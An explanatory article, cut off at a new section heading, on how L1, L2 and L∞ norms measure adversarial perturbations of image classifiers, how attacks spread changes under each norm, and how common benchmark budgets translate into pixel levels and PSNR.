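# L1 and L2 distortion of images: what the numbers measure and how they relate to visible quality loss

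## Why is the size of an image perturbation measured with norms?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Since 2013 researchers have known that a slight, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make a classifier return a wrong label, even when a person sees no difference. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly, but mislabels as "wombat" after a little noise is added.

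An attack needs a definition of a "slight" change that a computer can apply, because the search for an adversarial example may run the network thousands of times and a person cannot judge the candidate image at each step. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, gave this as the reason most research uses norms as a stand-in for human perception. Norms are formulas that turn the difference between two images into a single number. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave another reason. To mark a classifier's answer on an altered image as right or wrong, the tester needs the correct label for that image. Human labelling is slow and expensive, but if the altered image is close enough to the original, the tester can copy the original's label.

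### Images, classifiers and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, called coordinates. Each pixel has three coordinates in a colour image (red, green and blue) and one in a grey-scale image. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a widely used test set, are grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Files commonly store each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers on attacks usually divide by 255, so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and one level, the smallest step such a file can record, is 1/255, or about 0.004.

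Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, the list of d differences between the changed image and the original. The classifier C computes a probability for each possible label and returns the most probable one. An attack succeeds when

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every coordinate of x + δ still between 0 and 1. Here ‖δ‖ is the chosen norm and ε is the budget, the largest norm value that the attack may use. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label t, so its first condition is C(x + δ) = t.

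By 2018, Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", had come to prefer a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. Norms matter only under the narrower definition, which requires the input to stay close to an original.

### The four norms

The toy example is a perturbation with four coordinates, (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2). In the formulas, δᵢ is the change to coordinate i, and Σᵢ means "add up over all coordinates".

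- L0 is the number of coordinates that changed at all: ‖δ‖₀ = the count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0. For the toy perturbation it is 3.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|. Here 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²). Here √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|. Here it is 0.2.

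L1 and L2 are the p = 1 and p = 2 cases of ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and L∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity. L0, the number of nonzero entries in δ, is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double it, but researchers treat it as one.

Papers use different conventions for these norms, so their figures can't always be compared directly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measures L0 in pixels, counting a pixel once if any of its three colours has changed. It also scales pixel values from 0 to 1, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 of 1.0, whereas the same change on a 0-to-255 scale would give 255.

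### Two kinds of attack, two kinds of score

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y.

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and tries to do as much damage as possible inside it. Damage here means the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

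Most of the well-known attacks either search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds or keep the perturbation within a fixed budget. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) describes attacks of both kinds. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation. The fast gradient sign method uses a budget, ε. It computes whether raising or lowering each coordinate would increase the loss, then moves all the coordinates by ε in those directions at once. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the result back within the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent also restarts that procedure from many points within the budget.

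A minimum-norm attack is more informative than a fixed-budget attack because its results give the success rate at every budget ε, rather than at just one. The attack finds a distance for each image, and the success rate at ε is the share of images whose distance is at most ε.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the model to misclassify while staying within its budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The two measures therefore have different denominators. Suppose a model labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and an attack turns 38 of those 95 into errors. The attack success rate is 38/95, or 40%, and the robust accuracy is 57/100, or 57%.

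Both scores depend on how good the attack is. A weak attack can make a model look robust, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that computing the true figure exactly is generally intractable, and that three re-examinations had found a total of 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. Neither score can be interpreted without a norm and a budget. Papernot and colleagues' example of good reporting practice gives a test accuracy of 97.9% under "fgsm with eps of 0.3", but readers can identify the norm only if they know that the fast gradient sign method is an L∞ attack.

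### How each norm entered the field

L2 was the first norm used. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the minimum-norm problem in L2, which is to find the nearest image to x that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance and the network's loss for the wrong class, and varied the weight until they had the smallest perturbation that worked. They didn't say why they chose L2, but the most likely reason is convenience, since squared distance is smooth and standard optimisers handle it well. They reported distortion as a root-mean-square, which is L2 divided by √d, so their figures look much smaller than the L2 values in later papers.

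L∞ followed a year later, justified by the limited precision of cameras and image files. An 8-bit image, for example, discards all information below 1/255 of the full range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs if every coordinate differs by less than the precision of the sensor or storage format. This condition limits the largest change to any coordinate, which is what L∞ measures.

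The L∞ norm also suits one explanation of why attacks work. A linear model multiplies each coordinate of the image by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ shifts its output by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ. If the L∞ norm of δ can be at most ε, the attacker maximises the shift by setting each δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of wᵢ. The shift is then ε·m·d, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and d is the number of coordinates. It grows with d while the L∞ distortion stays at ε, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

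"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not base all its budgets on the 8-bit argument. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, it uses ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after that network's own rescaling. For MNIST it uses ε = 0.25, or about 64 levels, which is more than any storage format discards. At this budget, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. A footnote justifies the larger budget on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially encode ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The paper therefore uses "small" both for changes too slight to record and for changes that are plainly visible but leave the digits legible.

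Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the L∞ norm a "reasonable but arbitrary" choice. Changing only the top-left pixel by ε gives the same L∞ norm as changing every pixel by ε, though the two changes look very different to a human observer. They suggested that L1 or L2 would better match human perception, because both take account of how many pixels change. They thought the choice had little practical importance, except that it determines the direction in which an attack moves. On a linear model, an L2 attack moves in the direction of the weight vector, δ = εw/‖w‖₂, while an L∞ attack uses only the signs of the weights.

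I think they conceded too much there, and also claimed slightly too much for the summing norms.

L2 rises with the area of the picture that changes, as Tanay and Griffin wanted, but it also rises with the number of pixels used to record the same picture. In one of their experiments, they trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, once on the original 28-by-28 digits and once on versions enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels, and in each case chose the L2 budget at which 99% of the test digits were misclassified. The budget was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, yet the perturbations looked equally strong.

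Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each of L0, L2 and L∞. They chose these norms mostly because earlier papers had used them and because defensive distillation, the defence they set out to break, was claimed to be secure under two of them. They relied on earlier work for the view that these norms approximate human perceptual distance reasonably well, said they "pass no judgement" on which norm is best, and left the design of a better measure to others.

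That left L1. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, introduced the elastic-net attack, which minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

where f measures how far the classifier still is from giving the target label, and c and β set the weight of each part. With β = 0 it reduces to the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. L1 versions of the fast gradient method already existed, so this was not the first L1 attack, but Chen and colleagues were right that the norm had received little attention. They offered several arguments for it. L1 measures the total amount of change. It is the usual convex substitute for L0, meaning that it favours perturbations confined to few coordinates while remaining much easier to minimise than a count. And it had a long record in image denoising and in sparse recovery, the reconstruction of signals with few non-zero entries. None of this is evidence about viewers.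 (They also call L1 the "total variation" of the perturbation, a term that in image processing normally refers to differences between neighbouring pixels, which is another quantity altogether.)

### What a small norm may be meant to guarantee

The reasons above rest on different purposes for bounding the norm. The most demanding purpose is to ensure that nobody can see the change. Gilmer and colleagues call a perturbation indistinguishable if an observer who compares the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. This depends partly on how much time the observer has and how hard they look. Salamati and colleagues warned that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to be indistinguishable.

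A weaker guarantee is that the picture does not look worse. Chen and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wrote that attackers use L2 "to improve the visual quality". They credited this purpose to Carlini and Wagner, who had not claimed it for L2 in particular. A change can be visible without reducing quality. Someone who flips between a photograph and a slightly brighter copy will notice the difference and may well prefer the copy.

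The bound may also be meant only to ensure that the picture still shows the same object. Gilmer and colleagues call this content preservation, and give the example of a pirate who streams a boxing match and alters the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers put up with odd cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight. Gilmer and colleagues found several plausible attacks of this kind, but no compelling real case in which the attacker needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original.

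An invisible change satisfies all of these requirements, at least as far as a human judge can tell. A visible change can preserve either the image's quality or what it depicts without preserving the other. For example, heavy noise makes a handwritten 4 look worse but leaves it a 4, whereas a few clean strokes can turn it into a 9 with no loss of quality.

Goodfellow chose a norm by considering whether the depicted object stays the same, and he argued against L2. He measured distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair of different digits in L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. A 4 covered in random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel was still readable as a 4, but its L2 distance from the original was 4.8. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noisy 4 therefore also allows a change of digit. L1 had the same problem in this example (21.7 for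 the 4 and the 9, 116.0 for the noise). L∞ avoided it, since the noise measured 0.3 and no two different digits were closer than 0.76. He explained that an L∞ limit prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation on a few pixels, and so from erasing or drawing a complete stroke. He allowed that L0 and L1 might do better on other examples, and mostly wanted to discourage the use of L2. Lecture slides by Goodfellow (2016) had already shown three perturbations with the same L2 norm of 3.96. One changed the true class, one was random and left the class unchanged, and one produced an image that belonged to no class.

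The purpose also determines how large the budget ε should be. If the change has to be invisible, ε must stay below what people can detect. Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without altering the object, because a larger budget tests the classifier on more images. He called the wish to keep perturbations imperceptible a common misconception. His disagreement with Tanay and Griffin over L∞ therefore comes partly from asking a different question. They asked which norm matches how strong a change looks to people, while he asked which one keeps a 4 from becoming a 9.

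## How do L1 and L2 add up changes across an image?

An image with four coordinates could be changed by (0.4, 0, 0, 0) or by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Both perturbations have an L1 of 0.4, but the first has an L2 of 0.4 and the second has an L2 of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2.

The difference comes from squaring, which makes each equal increase in the change to a coordinate add more than the last. Raising an untouched coordinate by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum of squares. Raising the change from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, seven times as much. In L1, both steps add 0.1. An attacker with an L2 limit can therefore make a larger total change by spreading it across many coordinates, whereas an L1 limit allows the same total however the attacker spreads it.

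### How far apart the norms can be

For any perturbation of an image with d coordinates,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d · L2 ≤ d · L∞.

The sum under the L2 root includes the square of the largest change, so L2 cannot be smaller than L∞. The square of L1 is the sum of the squared changes plus products that are never negative, so L1 is at least L2. The third inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here means that the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The last inequality holds because none of the d squared changes exceeds L∞ squared.

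A perturbation that changes a single coordinate turns the first two inequalities into equalities. One that changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down, does the same for the last two. The two example perturbations are at these extremes:

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 | √d · L2 | d · L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

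With four coordinates, L1 is at most twice L2, but the largest possible ratio, √d, grows with image size. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour images, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 0.5 as the standard L2 budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with that L2 can have any L1 from 0.5 to about 28. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest possible ratio is about 388.

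### Effective support

The ratio of L1 to L2 depends only on how the change is spread, because doubling the perturbation doubles both norms. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, square this ratio to get the effective support:

S = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂².

For (0.4, 0, 0, 0), S is 0.16/0.16 = 1, and for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it is 0.16/0.04 = 4. If a perturbation changes k coordinates by equal amounts, S is k. If the amounts are unequal, S is lower than the number of changed coordinates. For example, (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) changes two coordinates but has an S of 1.6, because one of them accounts for three quarters of the total change. S lies between 1 and d by the inequalities above. It is often more informative than L0, which counts a change of 0.0001 the same as a change of 0.5.

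Some papers use the Hoyer measure instead, (√d − L1/L2)/(√d − 1). It is 1 when a single coordinate changes and 0 when all change equally. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) uses it as one of two measures of sparsity. L1/L2 is the square root of S, so the Hoyer measure expresses S relative to the size of the image. An effective support of 100 gives a Hoyer value of about 0.67 on an MNIST digit and 0.98 on a 224-by-224 colour photograph.

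### The best perturbation against a linear score

Why attackers concentrate the change under one norm and spread it under the other depends on what they gain from each coordinate. Let g be the gradient of the loss, a list of d numbers in which gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i rises. For a small perturbation the loss grows by roughly Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, which is a linear score. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked out the perturbation that maximises this sum under any p-norm budget ε:

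δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the best perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, proportional to the gradient. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and every ratio below 1 shrinks to nothing. All of the budget then goes to the coordinate with the largest gradient. If several coordinates tie for the largest, any division of the budget among them is equally good. (Lyu and colleagues' formula for p = 1 gives each tied coordinate the full ε, which overspends. The limit that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, derive for the same expression shares it equally.)

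The same two answers follow from how much each change adds to the distortion, as described earlier. Each extra unit of change to coordinate i gains the attacker |gᵢ|. Under L2, that unit adds about 2|δᵢ| to the sum of squares. If |gᵢ|/|δᵢ| differs between coordinates, the attacker can do better by moving some of the change to where the ratio is higher. At the optimum the ratio is therefore the same everywhere, which makes δ proportional to g. Under L1, an extra unit adds the same amount to the distortion in every coordinate, however much that coordinate has already changed, so the attacker has no reason to change any coordinate except the one with the largest |gᵢ|.

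Suppose the gradient of the loss is g = (5, 3, 1, 1), which has an L2 norm of 6. With an L2 budget of 0.6, the best perturbation is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 3.6 and has an L1 norm of 1.0. With an L1 budget of 1.0, the best perturbation is (1, 0, 0, 0), which raises the loss by 5. But its L2 norm is 1.0, and if it were scaled down to fit the L2 budget of 0.6, it would raise the loss by only 3.0.

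The L2 solution has the same effective support as the gradient, 2.8 in this example. L2 attacks on image classifiers spread their changes widely because the gradients of these networks usually cover many coordinates, whereas an L2 attack on a classifier that relied on one pixel would change only that pixel.

An attack can also have an L1 budget without making sparse changes. Chen and colleagues compared their elastic-net attack with an L1 version of the fast gradient method, which divides the gradient by its L1 norm. This sets the perturbation's L1 size but keeps the direction that is best for L2. The average distortions they report on CIFAR-10 imply an effective support of about 1,230 coordinates for the L1 version, compared with 1,170 for the L2 version.

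The loss of a real network is only roughly linear, so its gradient g changes as the image is altered. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the optimal perturbation δ still satisfies the formula if the gradient is taken at the altered image, x + δ, rather than at x. Since δ then appears on both sides of the formula, attacks have to approximate it in steps.

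An L1 attack makes slow progress when each step changes a single coordinate. Tramèr and Boneh found in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that the attack did much better when each step changed a larger set of high-gradient coordinates, and they called this version SLIDE.

### What the pixel limits change

The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is possible only if the first coordinate starts at 0, since no coordinate can go above 1. Croce and Hein's L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but each coordinate can change by at most 1, so the sparsest solution, which puts the whole budget into one coordinate, is never possible. They argued that earlier L1 attacks were weaker than they should have been because those attacks did not properly account for the limits on coordinate values.

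The room of coordinate i is the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the score, which is 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive and xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. Croce and Hein proved that the best perturbation of a linear score under an L1 budget moves coordinates by their full room, one at a time, in decreasing order of gradient magnitude, until the budget runs out. The last coordinate moves only as far as the remaining budget allows.

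Let the image be x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2), with g = (5, 3, 1, 1) and an L1 budget of 1.0 as before. The first coordinate can increase by at most 0.5 and the second by at most 0.4, which leaves 0.1 of the budget for the third (or, equally well, the fourth). The resulting perturbation, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), raises the loss by 3.8 instead of 5, and its effective support is 2.4 instead of 1.

If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate could change by 0.5 on average before reaching its limit, so a budget of ε would push about 2ε coordinates to their limits. Croce and Hein calculated the exact expected number for ε = 12 and got 24.67, out of about 3,000 coordinates. Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly. In a picture of pure black and white, each coordinate can change by either 0 or 1 in the direction that helps the attack, so the same budget would push only 12 coordinates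 to their limits.

The limits also set a minimum effective support, S, for any perturbation. Each change is at most 1 in absolute value, so its square is no larger than its absolute value. L2 squared is therefore at most L1, and S is at least L1. A perturbation with an L1 of 12 has an effective support of at least 12 and an L2 of at most √12, or about 3.5.

The limits on pixel values matter less under L∞ and L2, because their usual budgets are far smaller. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the limits affect only coordinates within eight levels of black or full brightness. At an L2 budget of 0.5, no coordinate can move by more than 0.5, and most move by a tiny fraction of that. When a coordinate reaches its limit under L2, the changes to the others grow slightly to use up the budget, staying in proportion to the gradient.

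An L1 attack that ignores the limits on pixel values can get stuck. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, noted that an attack that changes one coordinate per step may select a pixel that is already at 0 or 1, fail to move it, and select it again at the next step. They restricted each step to coordinates that still had room to move.

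### Returning to the budget

After each step, projected gradient descent moves to the nearest point within its budget. This move, called projection, uses L2 distance to find the nearest point even when the budget is in L1.

If ‖δ‖₂ is larger than the L2 budget ε, the attack projects δ by multiplying every coordinate by ε/‖δ‖₂. With a budget of 0.3, the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.25, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05). Every change halves, so the effective support stays at 2.8.

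For an L1 budget, projection is soft thresholding. The attack shrinks every change by the same amount λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and chooses λ so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε. With an L1 budget of 0.6, λ is 0.1 and the same perturbation becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0), with an effective support of 1.8. Reducing any non-zero change by 0.01 lowers L1 by 0.01, so the shortest way back to the budget is to reduce all the changes equally, leaving any that reach zero at zero. L1 attacks can therefore change many coordinates in one step and still finish with a sparse perturbation.

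Chen and colleagues' elastic-net attack has no preset budget, but it applies soft thresholding at every step, with λ fixed at β, the weight on the L1 part of its objective. They first tried to minimise the same objective with Carlini and Wagner's method, which keeps each pixel in range by rewriting it as a smooth function of an unrestricted variable. With that method, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST barely changed the average L1 (22.5 against 22.3). With soft thresholding, the same increase cut the average L1 from 22.6 to 13.6, while L2 rose from 1.95 to 2.40.

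The pixel limits complicate projection too. SLIDE and Maini and colleagues' attack both projected onto the L1 budget first and then clipped any pixel that was out of range, which leaves part of the budget unused. Suppose a step on the four-coordinate image above produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0) and the L1 budget is 1.0. Soft thresholding with λ = 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), and clipping the first coordinate to its limit of 0.5 leaves (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0), with an L1 of only 0.8. The exact projection applies both constraints together. Because the first coordinate is capped at 0.5, λ can be 0.1, and the result is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), which uses the whole budget.

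Croce and Hein showed that this exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute than the ordinary one. In their simulations, the older method fell far short of the budget when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, and SLIDE changes 31 per step. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L2 attacks, robust accuracy was 32.3% after 100 steps of SLIDE and 27.1% after 100 steps of their own attack, both with an L1 budget of 12. Their attack also adjusts its step size and the number of coordinates it changes as it runs, so the projection doesn't account for all of that gap.

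### How sparse the attacks are in practice

Chen and colleagues report average distortions that allow a rough comparison between attacks designed for different norms. For each attack, the table gives the effective support implied by these averages, which is the square of the ratio of average L1 to average L2 distortion. This can differ from the average effective support across images. All three attacks succeeded on every image, against undefended networks from 2017 or earlier.

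| Attack | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet photographs (d = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, L∞ | 423 | 2,400 | 173,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 130 | 1,210 | 108,000 |
| Elastic-net, lowest L1 | 41 | 98 | 655 |

This order matches the linear analysis's prediction, and the gap between L1 and L2 is widest on the largest images. More recent L1 attacks are also sparse. Shirian and colleagues ran Croce and Hein's attack with L1 budgets of at most 4 on CIFAR-10 and at most 20 on ImageNet, and found median effective supports of 37 and 215, or about 1.2% and 0.14% of the coordinates. These are still more than four times the 2ε coordinates that a single best step would change. The one-step analysis correctly predicts that L1 attacks are sparse, but underestimates how many coordinates a many-step attack on a real network will change.

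It is also less reliable for values of p close to 1. Duhme and colleagues attacked nine types of network on four image sets, using norms from p = 1 to p = 2 and setting each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but it had a peak near p = 1.3, although in theory it should be highest at p = 1. They attribute this mainly to switching algorithms, since they used Croce and Hein's attack at p = 1 and a different one for every larger p. On most networks, Croce and Hein's attack at p = 1 changed more coordinates than the other attack at p = 1.01, although the two norms are almost identical. The number of coordinates that an L1 attack changes therefore depends on its search method as well as on the norm.

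## What does a given L1 or L2 value amount to in pixel changes?

Papers that attack CIFAR-10 models often set budgets of 0.031 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. A reader can't tell from these numbers which budget allows the largest change, because L1 and L2 add up changes over all 3,072 coordinates and L∞ does not. Dividing by the size of the image gives averages that are easier to picture:

mean absolute change = L1/d

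root-mean-square (RMS) change = L2/√d

Multiplying the RMS or mean change by 255 converts it to pixel levels. On CIFAR-10, an L2 of 0.5 is an RMS change of 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3 levels. An L1 of 12 is a mean change of 12/3,072 = 0.0039, or 1.0 level. For a given perturbation, the RMS is higher than the mean unless every coordinate changes by the same amount.

Work on image compression usually restates L2 as PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. The mean squared change is L2²/d, and PSNR compares it with the square of the largest possible pixel value, which is 1 on a 0-to-1 scale:

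PSNR = 10·log₁₀(d/L2²) decibels.

A higher PSNR means less change. Halving L2 adds 6 dB, and dividing it by ten adds 20 dB. An RMS change of one level gives 48.1 dB, and the CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 gives 40.9 dB.

### One L1 value, 24 decibels

For images of a given size, the L2 distance determines PSNR exactly. The L1 distance does not, and the CIFAR-10 budget of 12 shows how much PSNR can vary at the same L1 distance.

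If an attacker spreads an L1 of 12 evenly, every coordinate changes by 12/3,072 = 1/256, just under one level. L2 is then 12/√3,072 = 0.217, and PSNR is 48.2 dB. The attacker could instead change only twelve coordinates, each by the full range, which is enough to turn four of the image's 1,024 pixels from black to white. L2 is then √12 = 3.46, and PSNR is 24.1 dB. The mean squared change is 256 times as large as in the even case, although L1 is the same.

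Between these extremes, PSNR depends on the effective support S. Since L2² = L1²/S,

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(d·S/L1²),

and each doubling of the effective support adds 3 dB. An L1 of 12 matches an L2 of 0.5 only when S is 576. With a smaller support it has the larger L2, and with a larger support it has the smaller one, so nobody can call an L1 budget of 12 stricter or looser than an L2 budget of 0.5 without knowing how the attack spreads its changes.

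An L1 of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image can give a PSNR from 28.9 to 57.7 dB. At the median effective support of 37 that Shirian and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the PSNR is 38.5 dB.

### Budgets in common use

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models that resist attacks, provides the nearest thing to an official set of budgets. It fixed L∞ at 8/255 and L2 at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it set only L∞, at 4/255. These values came from earlier papers, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same, rather than to keep the change invisible.

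RobustBench had no L1 ranking when it began. The usual L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, which Croce and Hein used, following Maini and colleagues, and recent papers still use it. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares methods for training models on attacked images, uses budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a change to such training, tests models at two sets of budgets, given here in the same order, first 2/255, 0.5 and 12, then 8/255, 1.5 and 12.

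Researchers agree less about L1 budgets on ImageNet. Shirian and colleagues used 10 and 20 for ordinary models, and 20 and 255 for a model trained to resist L∞ attacks.

The table converts these budgets to pixel changes for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. The values are for an attack that uses its whole budget, which under L∞ means changing every coordinate by the maximum. For L1, the table gives the range from a fully concentrated change to an evenly spread one. The L2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet allows nearly the same change per coordinate as 0.5 does on CIFAR-10, though it is not a RobustBench budget.

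| Images | Budget | Average change in levels | L2 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 2/255 | 2 | 0.43 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 (RMS) | 0.5 | 40.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 1.5 | 6.9 (RMS) | 1.5 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 12 | 1.0 (mean) | 3.46 to 0.22 | 24.1 to 48.2 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet | L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 12.2 | 30.1 |
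| ImageNet | L2 3.0 | 2.0 (RMS) | 3.0 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet | L1 20 | 0.03 (mean) | 4.5 to 0.05 | 38.8 to 77.5 |
| ImageNet | L1 255 | 0.43 (mean) | 16.0 to 0.66 | 27.7 to 55.4 |

The two standard CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different amounts of distortion. An attack that changes every channel value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 distance of 1.74, about 3.5 times the L2 budget of 0.5. In late 2020, the leaderboards on the RobustBench website (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) showed a best robust accuracy of 65.87% under the L∞ budget and 80.53% under the L2 budget. These scores come from different models, each trained for its own norm, but the L∞ attacks could also add about 11 dB more distortion. The two sets of budgets in *S2O* are better matched, because each L2 budget is close to the largest L2 distance its L∞ budget allows. The L1 budget is 12 in both sets.

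Attacks often leave much of an L∞ budget unused. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) built adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and recorded the smallest perturbations that also fooled another. For one pair of networks, three attacks had nearly the same average L∞, between 0.07 and 0.08, or 18 to 20 levels. Their average L2 was 2.69 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 7.52 for projected gradient descent and 19.8 for a fast-gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Those averages correspond to PSNRs of 43.2, 34.3 and 25.8 dB. If the attacks had changed every coordinate by the L∞ value, L2 would have been between 27 and 31.

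### Pixel scale and normalisation

Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies L1, L2 and L∞ by 255. The CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 0.5 become 3,060 and 127.5. PSNR stays the same if the peak value in its formula also changes from 1 to 255. Some software scales pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles all three norms compared with the 0–1 scale.

A budget can be impossible to interpret without a stated scale. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* gives "ε₂ = 2" as the budget for both L∞ and L1 in its ImageNet experiments. No coordinate can change by more than 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the L∞ budget probably means two levels on the 0-to-255 scale. The L1 budget could allow two coordinates to change by the full range or by only one level each, depending on the scale. The subscript normally stands for L2, so it doesn't clarify either budget.

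Conversion errors also occur when the scale is clear. Ozbulak and colleagues convert another paper's L∞ budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to roughly 25, 45 and 67 levels, but the last two should be 51 and 76.5. They correctly convert their own limit of 0.15 to 38 levels.

Input normalisation is harder to spot. Many networks subtract a fixed mean from each colour and then divide by a fixed standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect the difference between two images, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies that difference by 4. An attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 on normalised CIFAR-10 values can therefore change the actual pixels by at most 0.125 in L2. That is 0.58 levels RMS and 52.9 dB, not the 2.3 levels and 40.9 dB a reader would expect. If the three colours have different standard deviations, no single factor converts one L2 into the other, because the same pixel change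 adds more to the normalised L2 in one colour than in another. Shirian and colleagues avoided this by treating normalisation as part of the classifier and measuring every norm on the raw 0-to-1 pixels.

### Resolution

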